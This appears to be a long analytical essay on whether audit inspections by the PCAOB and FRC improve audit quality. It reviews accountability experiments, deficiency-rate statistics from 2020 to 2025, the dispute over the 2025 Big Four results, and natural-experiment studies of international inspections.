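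A dispute of this kind arose in the United States over the PCAOB's first substantive standard, which covered the testing of companies' internal controls. According to Gao and Zhang, the standard required more detail than many auditors considered necessary. In 2007 the Board dropped many of the requirements and acknowledged that they "could contribute to a checklist approach to compliance".

Their model also implies that a study done soon after a rule tightens will pick up the additional work but miss most of the lost skill, because auditors' expertise takes years to build up or decline. If inspectors' expectations act like a minimum standard, early studies of inspection could be too favourable in the same way.

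Gao and Zhang assume that every auditor obeys the standard because the penalty for disobeying is large enough, so their model has no inspector. They also assume that following the rules gives no protection from lawsuits. In an older model by Ronald Dye, which they summarise, compliance is a complete defence. Tightening standards can still backfire in Dye's model, because if they are too strict, auditors find it cheaper to accept the legal risk and do substandard work.

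Ewert and Wagenhofer (2019), in *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality*, model an enforcer, a manager who can manipulate earnings, and an auditor who responds strategically to both. In their model, stronger enforcement always reduces manipulation, but its effect on the auditor depends on how strong enforcement already is. When enforcement is weak, enforcement and auditing are complements, meaning that they reinforce each other. When it is strong, they can become substitutes, so that more of one goes with less of the other. A plausible reason is that strong enforcement deters managers from manipulating earnings, so the auditor has less reason to look for manipulation.

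The quality of audits and accounts can therefore rise or fall, depending on factors such as how risky the company's business is and how much of the accounts the auditor covers compared with the enforcer. Their earlier paper, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, showed that the quality of accounts could fall even if enforcement cost nothing, typically when enforcement became too strong. Unlike their enforcer, an inspector of audit files puts pressure on the auditor without directly deterring the manager. The part of their argument that depends on managers becoming more honest may therefore apply only weakly to PCAOB and FRC inspectors.

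### Explaining a decision or answering for its result

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people decide better when they must justify how they decided. They call this process accountability, and contrast it with outcome accountability, in which people answer only for how the decision turned out. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how different kinds of accountability affect judgements and choices. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) draws on that review and later studies, and reports that process accountability has usually done better in the laboratory.

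In laboratory experiments, people who had to explain their reasoning were less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. Their probability estimates were also better calibrated, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. One explanation is that having to answer for results makes people anxious, and anxious people think rigidly. Another is that asking people for reasons directs their attention to their method, while asking them to be accurate doesn't tell them how.

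Outcome accountability has done better than process accountability in some of these comparisons. Patil and colleagues cite work by de Langhe and co-authors, who found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks where people had to judge a pattern as a whole. Auditors do both: checking a discount calculation is analytical, while sensing that a company's sales, staffing and customer numbers don't fit together is closer to judging a pattern. Process review might therefore help least with judging patterns, which is also the hardest kind of judgement to record.

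In *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, Kim and Trotman (2015) told some auditors that they would have to justify their judgement process and others that they would have to justify their final judgements. The participants were novices and audit seniors, who have a few years' experience and run the daily work of an audit. Professional scepticism means keeping a questioning mind and examining evidence critically, and regulators often complain that auditors lack it. Auditors who expected to justify their process were more sceptical on the study's four measures, and novices improved more than seniors did. This supports process review, but less strongly for the experienced auditors who make the important judgements.

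Patil and colleagues give reasons why laboratory results may overstate the benefits of process accountability, and these reasons also apply to audit inspection. Most experimenters never told participants what the evaluator would count as a good procedure. People who don't know what their audience wants tend to think broadly, because they have to prepare for any objection. Auditors know what inspectors want because they work to published standards and can read past inspection findings. Process accountability could therefore encourage them to follow accepted practice even where that practice is poor.

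The experimenters were also friendlier to the process groups. Participants in these groups usually expected an interview about their thinking, which implied that they were worth listening to, while many in the outcome groups only stood to gain a cash bonus. Some of the benefit could have come from this difference in tone, and an inspector looking for deficiencies is less flattering to the person being inspected.

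Experiments with professionals give further reason to doubt that being watched always helps. *Do the Right Thing* used staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In *Who's Watching?*, 47 senior auditors and partners from one of the four largest accounting firms assessed whether a company could stay in business. Each worked under a joint audit, in which two firms share the work, under internal review, or under no review. Their judgement process did not differ between the groups, and the joint auditors reached the least sceptical conclusions. With only about 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in process.

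### When supervisors reward the result

Junior auditors answer first to their supervisors, who often judge by results even when the regulator doesn't. Suppose a junior notices that a client's sales have risen while its customer numbers have fallen. She spends two days investigating and finds an innocent explanation. She was right to look, but she has gone over budget and has no error to show for it, a situation researchers call costly scepticism.

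Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how supervisors rate such work and found an outcome effect, meaning that knowing the result changes the rating of identical conduct. Supervisors rated a sceptical auditor who found a misstatement higher than one who found an innocent explanation. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, report that the gap remained even when the supervisor had been kept informed and had approved the investigation.

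Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a follow-up with the same main title, found the effect again in three separate studies. They also tried to remove it by having the budget file explain that the extra hours came from sceptical work, but supervisors who had this explanation in writing still went by the outcome. This result weakens the case that better documentation will lead to fairer judgement.

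Researchers disagree about whether supervisors penalise auditors whose scepticism uncovers no misstatement. Brazel and his co-authors say they do. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, reply that these auditors could equally be rated lower than those who find a misstatement because supervisors reward the finding. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of the sceptical action, its result and the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalise those who found none, even for going over budget.

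The disagreement matters because most investigations find nothing. Suppose one red flag in twenty leads to a real error, and an auditor gains two points on an annual review for finding an error but loses one for finding nothing. The average investigation then changes the auditor's score by 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85 points, so a self-interested junior would ignore the red flag. If finding nothing loses no points, the average change is +0.1 and investigating is worthwhile. Brazel's group has the longer run of replications, but these most clearly show that auditors who find nothing get lower marks than luckier colleagues, which does not show that they would have done better by never looking. The experiments by Marshall and colleagues address that question more directly.

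Material errors appear to be rare. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite a study of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the tests found no misstatement, and in 90% any misstatement was no more than 0.5% of the recorded balance. About a quarter of the auditors in their own experiment had never detected a material misstatement.

That experiment tested the obvious remedy of rewarding sceptical work even when it finds nothing. It gave 112 audit seniors a case about a fictional client. They all read that they were new to the job and had already done some sceptical work that found nothing. Half then received a good evaluation for that work and half a middling one. Next they analysed the client's sales. The financial figures looked consistent, but non-financial measures such as the number of customers were falling by a small, moderate or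 severe amount. The main outcome was whether the auditors called for further investigation.

The reward backfired because auditors who received it saw it as unexpected luck that was unlikely to recur, which made them less inclined to take another risk. They recognised that the severe warning signs were inconsistent with the client's story, but were no more likely to act on them than on minor ones, and were less willing to tell their manager. The evidence is limited because the design leaves only about 19 auditors for each combination of reward and warning sign. The harmful effect is also indirect. It depends on the auditors' own reports of how they saw the reward, which is weaker evidence than a simple difference between randomly assigned groups.

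Later experiments suggest that auditors learn this caution at work. According to NC State (2021), the university where Brazel teaches, professional auditors reacted the same way in a second experiment, but graduate students who received the reward became more likely to follow up warning signs. In a third experiment, researchers told half of 71 accounting students that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism, and the reward had a stronger positive effect on that half. Students have less to lose than auditors with careers, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate what firms teach. But the comparison is consistent with a survey of 127 audit supervisors in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, in which supervisors rated costly scepticism more highly if they expected their own bosses to reward them for it.

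In *A matter of perspective*, Brown and Millar (2023) tested a simple intervention by asking some supervisors to put themselves in the junior's position before writing the evaluation. Those supervisors gave higher ratings for appropriate scepticism that turned up no error. They were also as likely to rate the junior "above expectations" in that case as when the same scepticism had turned up an error.

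### Fairness to the unlucky and credit for paperwork

These experiments support the main argument for process review, that it protects careful auditors from blame for bad luck. People find it hard to ignore an outcome they know, in accounting and elsewhere. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses, when the players should have performed about equally well. Coaches rated players much lower after the losses, and player turnover tripled.

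Ignoring outcomes completely would be a mistake, though. Suppose one audit team in ten is careless, careless teams miss 75% of material errors and careful ones miss 25%, and both kinds of team have clients equally prone to error. When a missed error comes to light, the chance that the team was careless rises from 10% to 25%. A regulator should then read the file, but three times out of four it would be reading the work of a careful team. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, similarly argue that a bad outcome should count for something when people judge auditors for negligence, and they found that people sometimes give it too much weight and sometimes too little.

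The case against process review is that a file can be defensible even if the audit isn't good. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's results suggest how this could happen without forgery. An auditor who notices a warning sign and keeps quiet may leave no trace for an inspector to find, and an inspector can hardly enforce the PCAOB's rule on keeping contradictory information for a doubt that nobody wrote down. Inspection then penalises the more candid auditor who records the sign but does too little about it, because that record is evidence for a finding.

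Still, pressure from inspectors may be better than the other pressures on auditors. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey in which auditors linked inspections with more scepticism, and tight time budgets and excessive documentation with less. An inspector can also give full credit for the two days a junior spent finding an innocent explanation, which a supervisor focused on the budget may not. But that credit goes to the firm, and the junior's promotion depends on the supervisor. Schaefer and Brazel therefore suggest that inspections of firms' quality control should consider how supervisors evaluate scepticism. A regulator that read only audit files could miss that a firm was teaching its staff not to investigate.

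Laboratory tasks leave out much of what would settle the argument. Participants receive a prepared set of evidence, so they can't decide to skip a test or leave an awkward email out of the file. They have no client that might leave and no fee that limits their hours, although the effort model suggests that the budget largely determines whether inspection adds work or only moves it. They expect to explain themselves soon after the task, whereas a PCAOB inspection comes months after the auditor has signed and covers only some audits. Auditors are also inspected year after year and can gradually learn which gaps lead to findings, which participants can't do in a single task.

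## What the published inspection grades show

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency, meaning too little evidence for the auditor's opinion, in 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. The rate may have fallen because these firms got much better at auditing, but it could also have fallen because inspectors chose different files or became more lenient, or because firms kept better records of much the same work.

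### Deficiency rates since 2020

The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It rose to 26% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

A PCAOB staff report from October 2026 gives the latest official figures, based on parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. The table's 2024 and 2025 figures come from Jha's (2026) summary of that report, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and its 2023 figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

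| Audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest American firms (Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other American firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| American firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
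| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

Some sources give 39% for all firms in 2024. That was the staff's estimate in March 2025, before they had finalised every inspection.

The bottom row is a poor guide to trends because the mix of firms changes every year. Suppose half the files come from firms that fail 10% of the time and half from firms that fail 50% of the time, so the overall rate is 30%. If the better firms supply 70% of the files the next year, the overall rate drops to 22% even if neither group's rate changes. But in 2025 the rate fell in every group except the foreign members of global networks, so a changing mix can't fully explain that year's drop.

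British results changed much less. The FRC inspected 116 audits in 2025/26 and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The professional bodies, which inspect the same firms' less prominent audits, use a similar label, "good or generally acceptable".

| Audits with one of the better grades | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
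| FRC, six largest firms | 74% | 76% | 74% | 86% | 83% |
| FRC, other firms | 22% | 38% | 21% | 38% | 46% |
| Professional bodies, six largest firms | 90% | 95% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Professional bodies, other firms | 72% | 76% | 85% | 81% | 92% |

Across the six largest firms, an average of 79% of inspected audits again got good results, but the number of audits with the worst grade fell from ten to three. Results varied widely between firms. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each got good results on at least 89% of their inspected audits, while BDO got them on 50% for the second year running.

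Elsewhere, results have been getting worse. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) covers inspections of the six largest global networks by regulators in 52 jurisdictions. The share of listed companies' audits with at least one significant finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 32%, 34% and, in 2025, 35%. The three-year average rose from 30% to 33%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). IFIAR and the networks have agreed to aim for 24% by 2027.

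The survey lags behind the American results for 2025, so it doesn't contradict them. It counts inspection reports issued in roughly the year to June 2025, and about 91% of the results concern accounts for 2023 or 2024. The PCAOB's 2025 inspections, which mostly covered accounts for 2024, led to reports a year later.

### Reasons a rate can move

Some of the movement in the grades is chance, because each firm's rate depends on a small number of deficient audits. Inspectors read 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. These correspond to three deficient audits each at Deloitte and EY, six at PwC and eight at KPMG.

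If the 64 files were a random sample from a large number of audits, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 1% to 13% with three findings and 6% to 23% with eight. These ranges overlap so much that the results are weak grounds for preferring EY to KPMG. In Britain, the FRC's 46% for smaller firms represents 6 audits out of 13, and the same calculation gives a range of 19% to 75%, so the rise from 38% the year before may be due to chance.

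The choice of files also affects the results, though how much seems to vary. PCAOB staff expected 39% of the audits they picked at random in 2023 to end up in Part I.A, and 40% of those they picked for risk. In 2024 the expected share fell to 19% for the random picks but only to 37% for the risk-based ones.

From 2022 to 2024, inspectors chose about three-quarters of the files they inspected at annually inspected firms based on risk. The 2024 figures imply that switching entirely to random selection would have cut the rate by less than half. The Big Four's rate fell by three-fifths in 2025, so even a complete switch would not explain the whole drop. Inspectors could also have picked less risky audits, or easier parts of them, without changing their broad method.

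The FRC tested the effect of selection more directly. In 2025/26 it added a sample of lower-risk audits to its usual selection at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. This suggests that choosing risky audits doesn't lower the British grades much. But the FRC inspected only 103 audits at these firms, so it could have missed a sizeable gap. For example, if 19 of 20 lower-risk audits (95%) and 67 of the other 83 (81%) had done well, the difference would still not be statistically significant on a standard test.

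Inspectors' strictness is harder to measure. In the same year, the professional bodies gave good grades to 92% of the audits they inspected at Britain's smaller firms, while the FRC gave them to 46%. The FRC says the gap may partly reflect the size and complexity of the audits it inspects. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from stricter grading unless the FRC and the professional bodies grade the same files.

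The line between a serious finding and a minor one can also move. In 2024, the share of inspected audits with a serious, Part I.A deficiency fell, but PCAOB inspectors found at least one deficiency of any kind in 76% of randomly chosen audits and 74% of risk-based ones, up from 67% for both in 2023. Firms may have fixed their worst problems first. Inspectors may have searched harder for small breaches, since they carried out certain procedures on every inspected audit that year. They may also have put problems in Part I.B that would once have gone into Part I.A.

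Better paperwork is the hardest explanation for better grades to rule out from inspection results, because inspectors see an audit mainly through its file. PCAOB staff attribute the improvement in 2024 to more work done together on site, more training for junior staff, larger central support teams and closer supervision. EY credits its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and people. Any of these could improve the audit, the record of the audit or both.

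One figure suggests that the gains of 2024 went beyond the parts of the file that firms expect inspectors to read. Each year inspectors also look at some routine areas they have seldom reviewed before, such as accruals or ordinary expenses. They found deficiencies in 14% of these areas in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If firms had improved only the usual focus areas, this rate should not have fallen. But the drop is modest, and better record-keeping across the whole file could also have produced it.

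### The dispute over the 2025 results

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, thinks the 2025 results are too good to be true. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds that chance alone produced EY's improvement, from 28% to 5%, at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four as a group at 1 in 14,000. These figures cover only random variation between samples, so they don't show whether the audits were better, the files easier or the grading softer.

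Kramer then compares the Big Four's 2025 rate with the trend. Extending a line through their rates from 2022 to 2024 gives 17% for 2025, and starting the line in 2023 gives 14%. The actual rate was 8%, even though he would have expected progress to slow as the rate approached zero.

This is the weaker part of his case. Two or three data points are too few for a good forecast, and the rate has moved quickly before, rising by ten percentage points in 2022. Good firms have also had rates as low as 8% before, since inspectors found deficiencies in only 2 of 53 Deloitte audits in 2020. EY's result is harder to explain. *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* (2026), from the accounting news site Going Concern, puts the firm's 2022 rate at 46%. The rate then fell by nine points a year for two years and by 23 points in the third.

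Kramer's other evidence is circumstantial. The previous year's reports on the Big Four were all dated 26 February 2025. This time the reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. He suspects that one or more firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings its staff had proposed. He thinks an appeal to the SEC is a less likely explanation, because the PCAOB published none of the blacked-out reports that usually accompany one.

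The PCAOB's chairman and his chief of staff used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on such appeals. Kramer asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about the firm. He has no evidence that anyone interfered. He admits his account piles one speculation on another, but he considers it even more speculative to assume that all four firms made huge improvements at once.

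The political background gives him some reason for suspicion. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially, and enforcement had slowed before the new Board arrived. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit cases completed in 2025 before the previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year. However, an outgoing chair may hurry to finish cases, and enforcement staff don't grade inspections.

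Going Concern objects that the new members were not in office during the 2025 inspections. The new chairman and two other members took their seats on 10 February 2026, after the PCAOB had already reported that results were improving. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that George Botic, the acting chair, said in September 2025 that preliminary results for the six largest firms showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies than in 2024. He credited the firms' efforts.

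This is good evidence that the decline had begun before the new Board could affect it. But the excerpts from his remarks give no rate, and the Board can change a finding until it issues the report. If the preliminary rate for the Big Four was, say, 15%, both Botic and Kramer could be right.

The results for other firms don't fit the idea that the regulator favoured the biggest ones. The rate at the other annually inspected American firms fell from 52% to 18%, a steeper drop in percentage points than the Big Four's, and these firms have less influence in Washington. General leniency would fit better, but the rate at foreign members of the global networks rose slightly. There may be several causes. At least part of the fall probably reflects changes at the firms, since it began in 2024 under a Board that was publicly pressing them to improve. The published figures can't show how much of the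 rest reflects a change at the regulator.

The PCAOB has not fully explained the results. In March 2025 it published a staff analysis alongside the reports on the largest firms, but in August 2026 it released the reports without one. When the analysis followed in October, chairman Demetrios Logothetis said that the PCAOB was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results", according to Jha.

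The profession replied through the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The CAQ says the reports show that firms are making meaningful progress. It also warns that results may not be comparable from year to year, and if so, that undercuts the claim of progress. The CAQ says the rate at the six largest firms fell by 13%, but it actually halved, falling 13 percentage points from 26% to 13%.

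### One restatement in 312 audits

Investors care about deficient audits mainly because such audits might let more errors through. The CAQ suggests that they rarely do. It reports that only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The PCAOB found 39 of the 312 audits deficient, or 13%.

The numbers are too small to show that nearly all of these deficiencies were unimportant. Suppose that 4% of companies' accounts contain a material error before the audit, and that an adequate audit misses a quarter of these errors while a deficient one misses three-quarters. Then 1% of accounts are wrong after an adequate audit and 3% after a deficient one. Suppose also that only a third of the remaining errors are ever discovered, the share that Dyck and colleagues estimated for the years around Enron's collapse.

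In that case the grades are informative, because a deficient audit is three times as likely to leave the accounts wrong. If the grades were worthless, the same number of accounts could still be wrong, but a deficient audit would be no more likely than any other to have missed an error.

| Among the 39 deficient audits | Informative grades | Worthless grades |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given set of accounts is wrong | 3% | 1.25% |
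| Expected number of wrong accounts | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected number of restatements | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no restatement | 68% | 85% |
| Chance of exactly one restatement | 27% | 14% |

Whether the grades are informative or worthless, the most likely number of restatements is zero. If the one restatement that the CAQ counted came from a deficient audit, that would be slight evidence in the grades' favour, because the result is about twice as likely if the grades are informative. Ten more years like 2025 would yield about four restatements if the grades are informative and between one and two if they are worthless, but the counts could easily overlap by chance, so restatements this rare can neither confirm nor refute the grades.

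The count is also early and perhaps incomplete. The CAQ published it in August 2026, about a year and a half after auditors signed most of the opinions, and the misstatements that are discovered take about that long to surface, on average. At the recent market-wide rate of 1% to 2%, 312 sets of accounts would eventually produce three to six restatements. The CAQ's count may be lower because large firms' clients restate less often than other companies, because more restatements are still to come, or because the CAQ counted only those that arose from an inspection.

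National trends don't settle the matter either. Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, reports that American restatements fell by almost a fifth in 2025, continuing a long decline. That decline spans 2020 to 2022, when the Big Four's deficiency rate more than doubled. Companies restate accounts from earlier years, so the 2025 figure is weak evidence about the audits that inspectors read that year. IFIAR reports that 35 of the regulators it surveyed track whether their findings lead to material misstatements. In principle, they could combine their counts, and the larger pool of cases would help.

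### Comparing grades with other measures of quality

Because restatements are rare, researchers also use other measurable stand-ins, or proxies, for audit quality. Most of them describe the company's accounts and reflect its audit only indirectly.

| Proxy | What researchers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Whether the company later corrects its accounts | Rare, late, and silent about errors that nobody finds |
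| Abnormal accruals | The part of profit not yet matched by cash that a statistical model can't explain | An unusual business can look like a manipulated one |
| Small profits | Whether the company reports a profit only just above zero | Some companies really do earn very little |
| Going-concern opinions | Whether the auditor warned that the company might not survive | Few companies are close to failing |
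| Reported control weaknesses | Whether the auditor or company disclosed serious flaws in financial controls | More disclosures can mean worse controls or more careful auditors |
| Investors' response to earnings | How far the share price moves when profits beat or miss expectations | Prices react to much else besides trust in the accounts |
| Audit fees | What the company paid, after allowing for its size and complexity | A high fee can reflect more work, more risk or more bargaining power |

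Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. Abnormal accruals are the part of that difference that a model based on similar companies doesn't predict. If a company reports a profit of $50 million but collects $30 million of cash, its accruals are $20 million. Given the company's sales growth and equipment, the model might predict $12 million, which leaves $8 million as abnormal. Managers might have created that $8 million by booking sales too early, which a tougher auditor might have stopped, or the company may just have won a large order in December.

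Daniel Aobdia tested 15 academic proxies for audit quality in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019). He compared them with confidential data on how PCAOB inspectors and audit firms' own internal inspectors had judged individual audits. Three of the proxies (restatements, small profits and audit fees) were significantly associated with the inspectors' judgements.

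The link with restatements is the best available evidence that inspectors' grades are related to errors in the accounts, but the inspections themselves may cause part of that link. A firm that goes back to do the missing work may find an error that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Audits graded deficient would then lead to more restatements even if they had been no worse than the others.

The poor match with most of the other measures has two possible explanations. Proxies such as abnormal accruals may be too crude to pick up differences between audits, or inspectors may be grading something, such as the quality of the file, that has little effect on the accounts. Aobdia's comparison can't show which is right, because neither the grades nor the proxies identify which accounts were wrong. Given the poor match, though, a study that finds no change in abnormal accruals after inspections is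 weak evidence that audits stayed the same.

In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, the study that found peer review opinions uninformative, Gunny and Zhang also examined published inspection reports. Among the smaller firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, seriously deficient reports went with lower audit quality on proxies such as abnormal accruals. Public inspectors seem to have separated weak small firms from better ones when the profession's own reviewers did not. The result relies partly on a proxy that matched inspectors' judgements poorly in Aobdia's data. It also concerns the firms whose quality varies most, where differences are easiest to see. It offers little help in deciding whether a Big Four firm with a rate of 5% audits better than one with 13%.

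### Whether clients act on the reports

Audit committees have the most obvious use for inspection results, and the PCAOB intends them to use its reports. The PCAOB staff's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026) says that inspections and the reports on them can give committees valuable insights.

Early evidence suggested that companies gave little weight to the PCAOB's inspection reports. *Auditing the Auditors* (Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, 2010) examined whether audit firms gained or lost clients after their reviews. Firms' market shares had responded to the reports under the old system of peer review, but not after the PCAOB took over. Lennox and Pittman think this is because the public learned less from the new reports, since the PCAOB gave no overall verdict on a firm and kept its criticisms of quality control private.

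This result is odd given Gunny and Zhang's findings. Clients reacted to peer reviews, which apparently contained little information about quality, and ignored inspections, which contained more, at least for small firms. Whether clients react to a grade is therefore a bad test of its accuracy. Both studies date from the early years of inspection, when committees had few reports to compare and the PCAOB presented its findings differently.

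More recent evidence on how investors use the reports is limited. The CAQ cites its own survey of institutional investors, in which 80% agreed that audit performance metrics without sufficient context are not adequate for judging a specific audit or firm. Few people would disagree with that statement as worded, and the result doesn't show how often investors consult the reports or what they do afterwards.

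Audit committees can find out more than investors can. The New York Stock Exchange requires the committees of its listed companies to get a yearly report from their auditor on material issues authorities have raised about its audits in the past five years. Kramer thinks this report would cover inspection findings, including those that are never published. The PCAOB also allows audit firms to share non-public findings with their clients' committees.

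In his CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Kramer urges committees at the Big Four's clients to ask for the draft 2025 inspection report, the inspectors' comment forms for any finding that was later dropped, and the firm's letters of objection. These documents would show whether a firm's count of deficient audits was already 3 when the inspectors finished their work or became 3 only after the Board finished its work.

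## Natural experiments on whether inspection improved audits

Measures of American audit quality improved after PCAOB inspections began, but so much else changed in the same years that a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of inspection. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, cite a 2011 study by Carcello and co-authors, who found that abnormal accruals fell at Big Four clients after inspections. Any of several other changes at the time could have reduced abnormal accruals without inspections. Executives had to certify their companies' accounts from August 2002, and new rules on independent audit committees took effect in April 2003 (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*). From November 2004, auditors of American companies worth more than $75 million had to give an opinion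 on internal controls. Directors had also just seen Enron and WorldCom collapse.

Researchers therefore look for a comparison group whose auditors were not inspected. Most use a method called difference-in-differences, in which they subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the inspected group over the same years.

Suppose abnormal accruals fall from 6% of assets to 4% at clients of inspected auditors, and from 5% to 4.5% at clients of uninspected ones. A simple before-and-after comparison credits inspection with the whole two-point fall. Difference-in-differences gives a smaller estimate:

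effect = (4 − 6) − (4.5 − 5) = −1.5 percentage points

The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had been inspected. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

Every American firm that audits a listed company is subject to inspection, so American data alone offer no permanently uninspected group. Some researchers studied foreign auditors that inspectors could not reach. Others used the order in which inspectors visited American firms, or compared firms that received harsh reports with those that received mild ones.

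### Foreign auditors that inspectors could not reach

American law requires the PCAOB to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*, legal conflicts and concerns about sovereignty kept them out of China and certain European countries. *The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations* reports that between January 2011 and November 2017 the PCAOB announced 16 agreements with foreign regulators that had previously barred it. For some years, then, inspectors had access to the auditors of only some of the foreign companies listed in New York.

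Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the auditors of such companies. Those the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses in companies' controls than those it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managing their earnings. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, and the later gap appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

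The main threat to this result is that governments chose whether to admit inspectors. A government that admits a foreign regulator may also be tightening its own securities law. The lack of an earlier gap rules out many long-standing differences between the countries, but not reforms that arrived at the same time as the inspectors. Two of the three measures would also rise if auditors had simply become nervous and issued unnecessary warnings. The drop in earnings management is harder to explain this way, although nervous auditors may also push clients towards cautious accounting.

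Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, avoided much of the problem by comparing companies within countries that had admitted inspectors. They followed foreign auditors' American-listed clients after the auditors' first inspections. The comparison companies either had no American listing or used an auditor that the PCAOB had not inspected. Abnormal accruals fell at the inspected auditors' clients relative to the comparison companies. After the PCAOB published its reports, the clients' share prices also followed their reported figures more closely, a measure known as "value relevance".

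They also found that clients gained about as much whether or not the inspectors had reported deficiencies at their auditor. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that inspection works by correcting the faults it finds. Firms may have prepared for inspection so thoroughly that the inspectors' findings added little, or those findings may not have separated good firms from bad ones.

When the PCAOB inspected jointly with a local regulator, accruals improved more than when it inspected alone, but value relevance improved less. If investors had simply been noticing better audits, both measures should have improved most in the same places.

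Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that had no American listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. The PCAOB has no authority over these companies' audits, its inspectors don't read the audit files, and the other American reforms of 2002 don't apply to the companies. Fung and colleagues found that audit quality at these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement that came from the threat of inspection.

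Raman (2015) presented an earlier version of the work, *Does the PCAOB's International Inspection Program Improve Audit Quality*, which reported that registered auditors did better audits than unregistered ones only in countries that allowed inspections. If registration had merely marked out the better firms, registered auditors should have done better everywhere.

This is some of the best evidence against the suspicion that firms improve only the files inspectors might read. A firm that had only tidied its American files would have had no reason to audit a purely local company differently. Some doubt remains because foreign firms register to serve clients with American business, and many belong to global networks that were revising their methods in the same years. Comparing inspected and uninspected registered firms reduces this doubt, unless inspectors went first to the firms that were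 already improving.

If the spillover is real, Krishnan and colleagues probably understate the benefit of inspection, because some of their comparison companies shared an auditor with the inspected group. For example, if inspection improved audits by three points at an auditor's American-listed clients and by two points at its other clients, comparing the two groups would show a gain of only one point.

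All three papers emphasize the direction of the change over its size, so they are better evidence that inspection helped than of how much it helped.

### Internal control audits after critical reports

DeFond and Lennox used the content of inspection reports to make a comparison within the United States. They studied auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls over financial reporting. An auditor that finds a material weakness in those controls must issue a public adverse opinion.

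By 2009 auditors rarely gave adverse opinions on companies' controls, and the SEC suspected that they were missing weaknesses. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls, and the Big Four's figures changed quickly.

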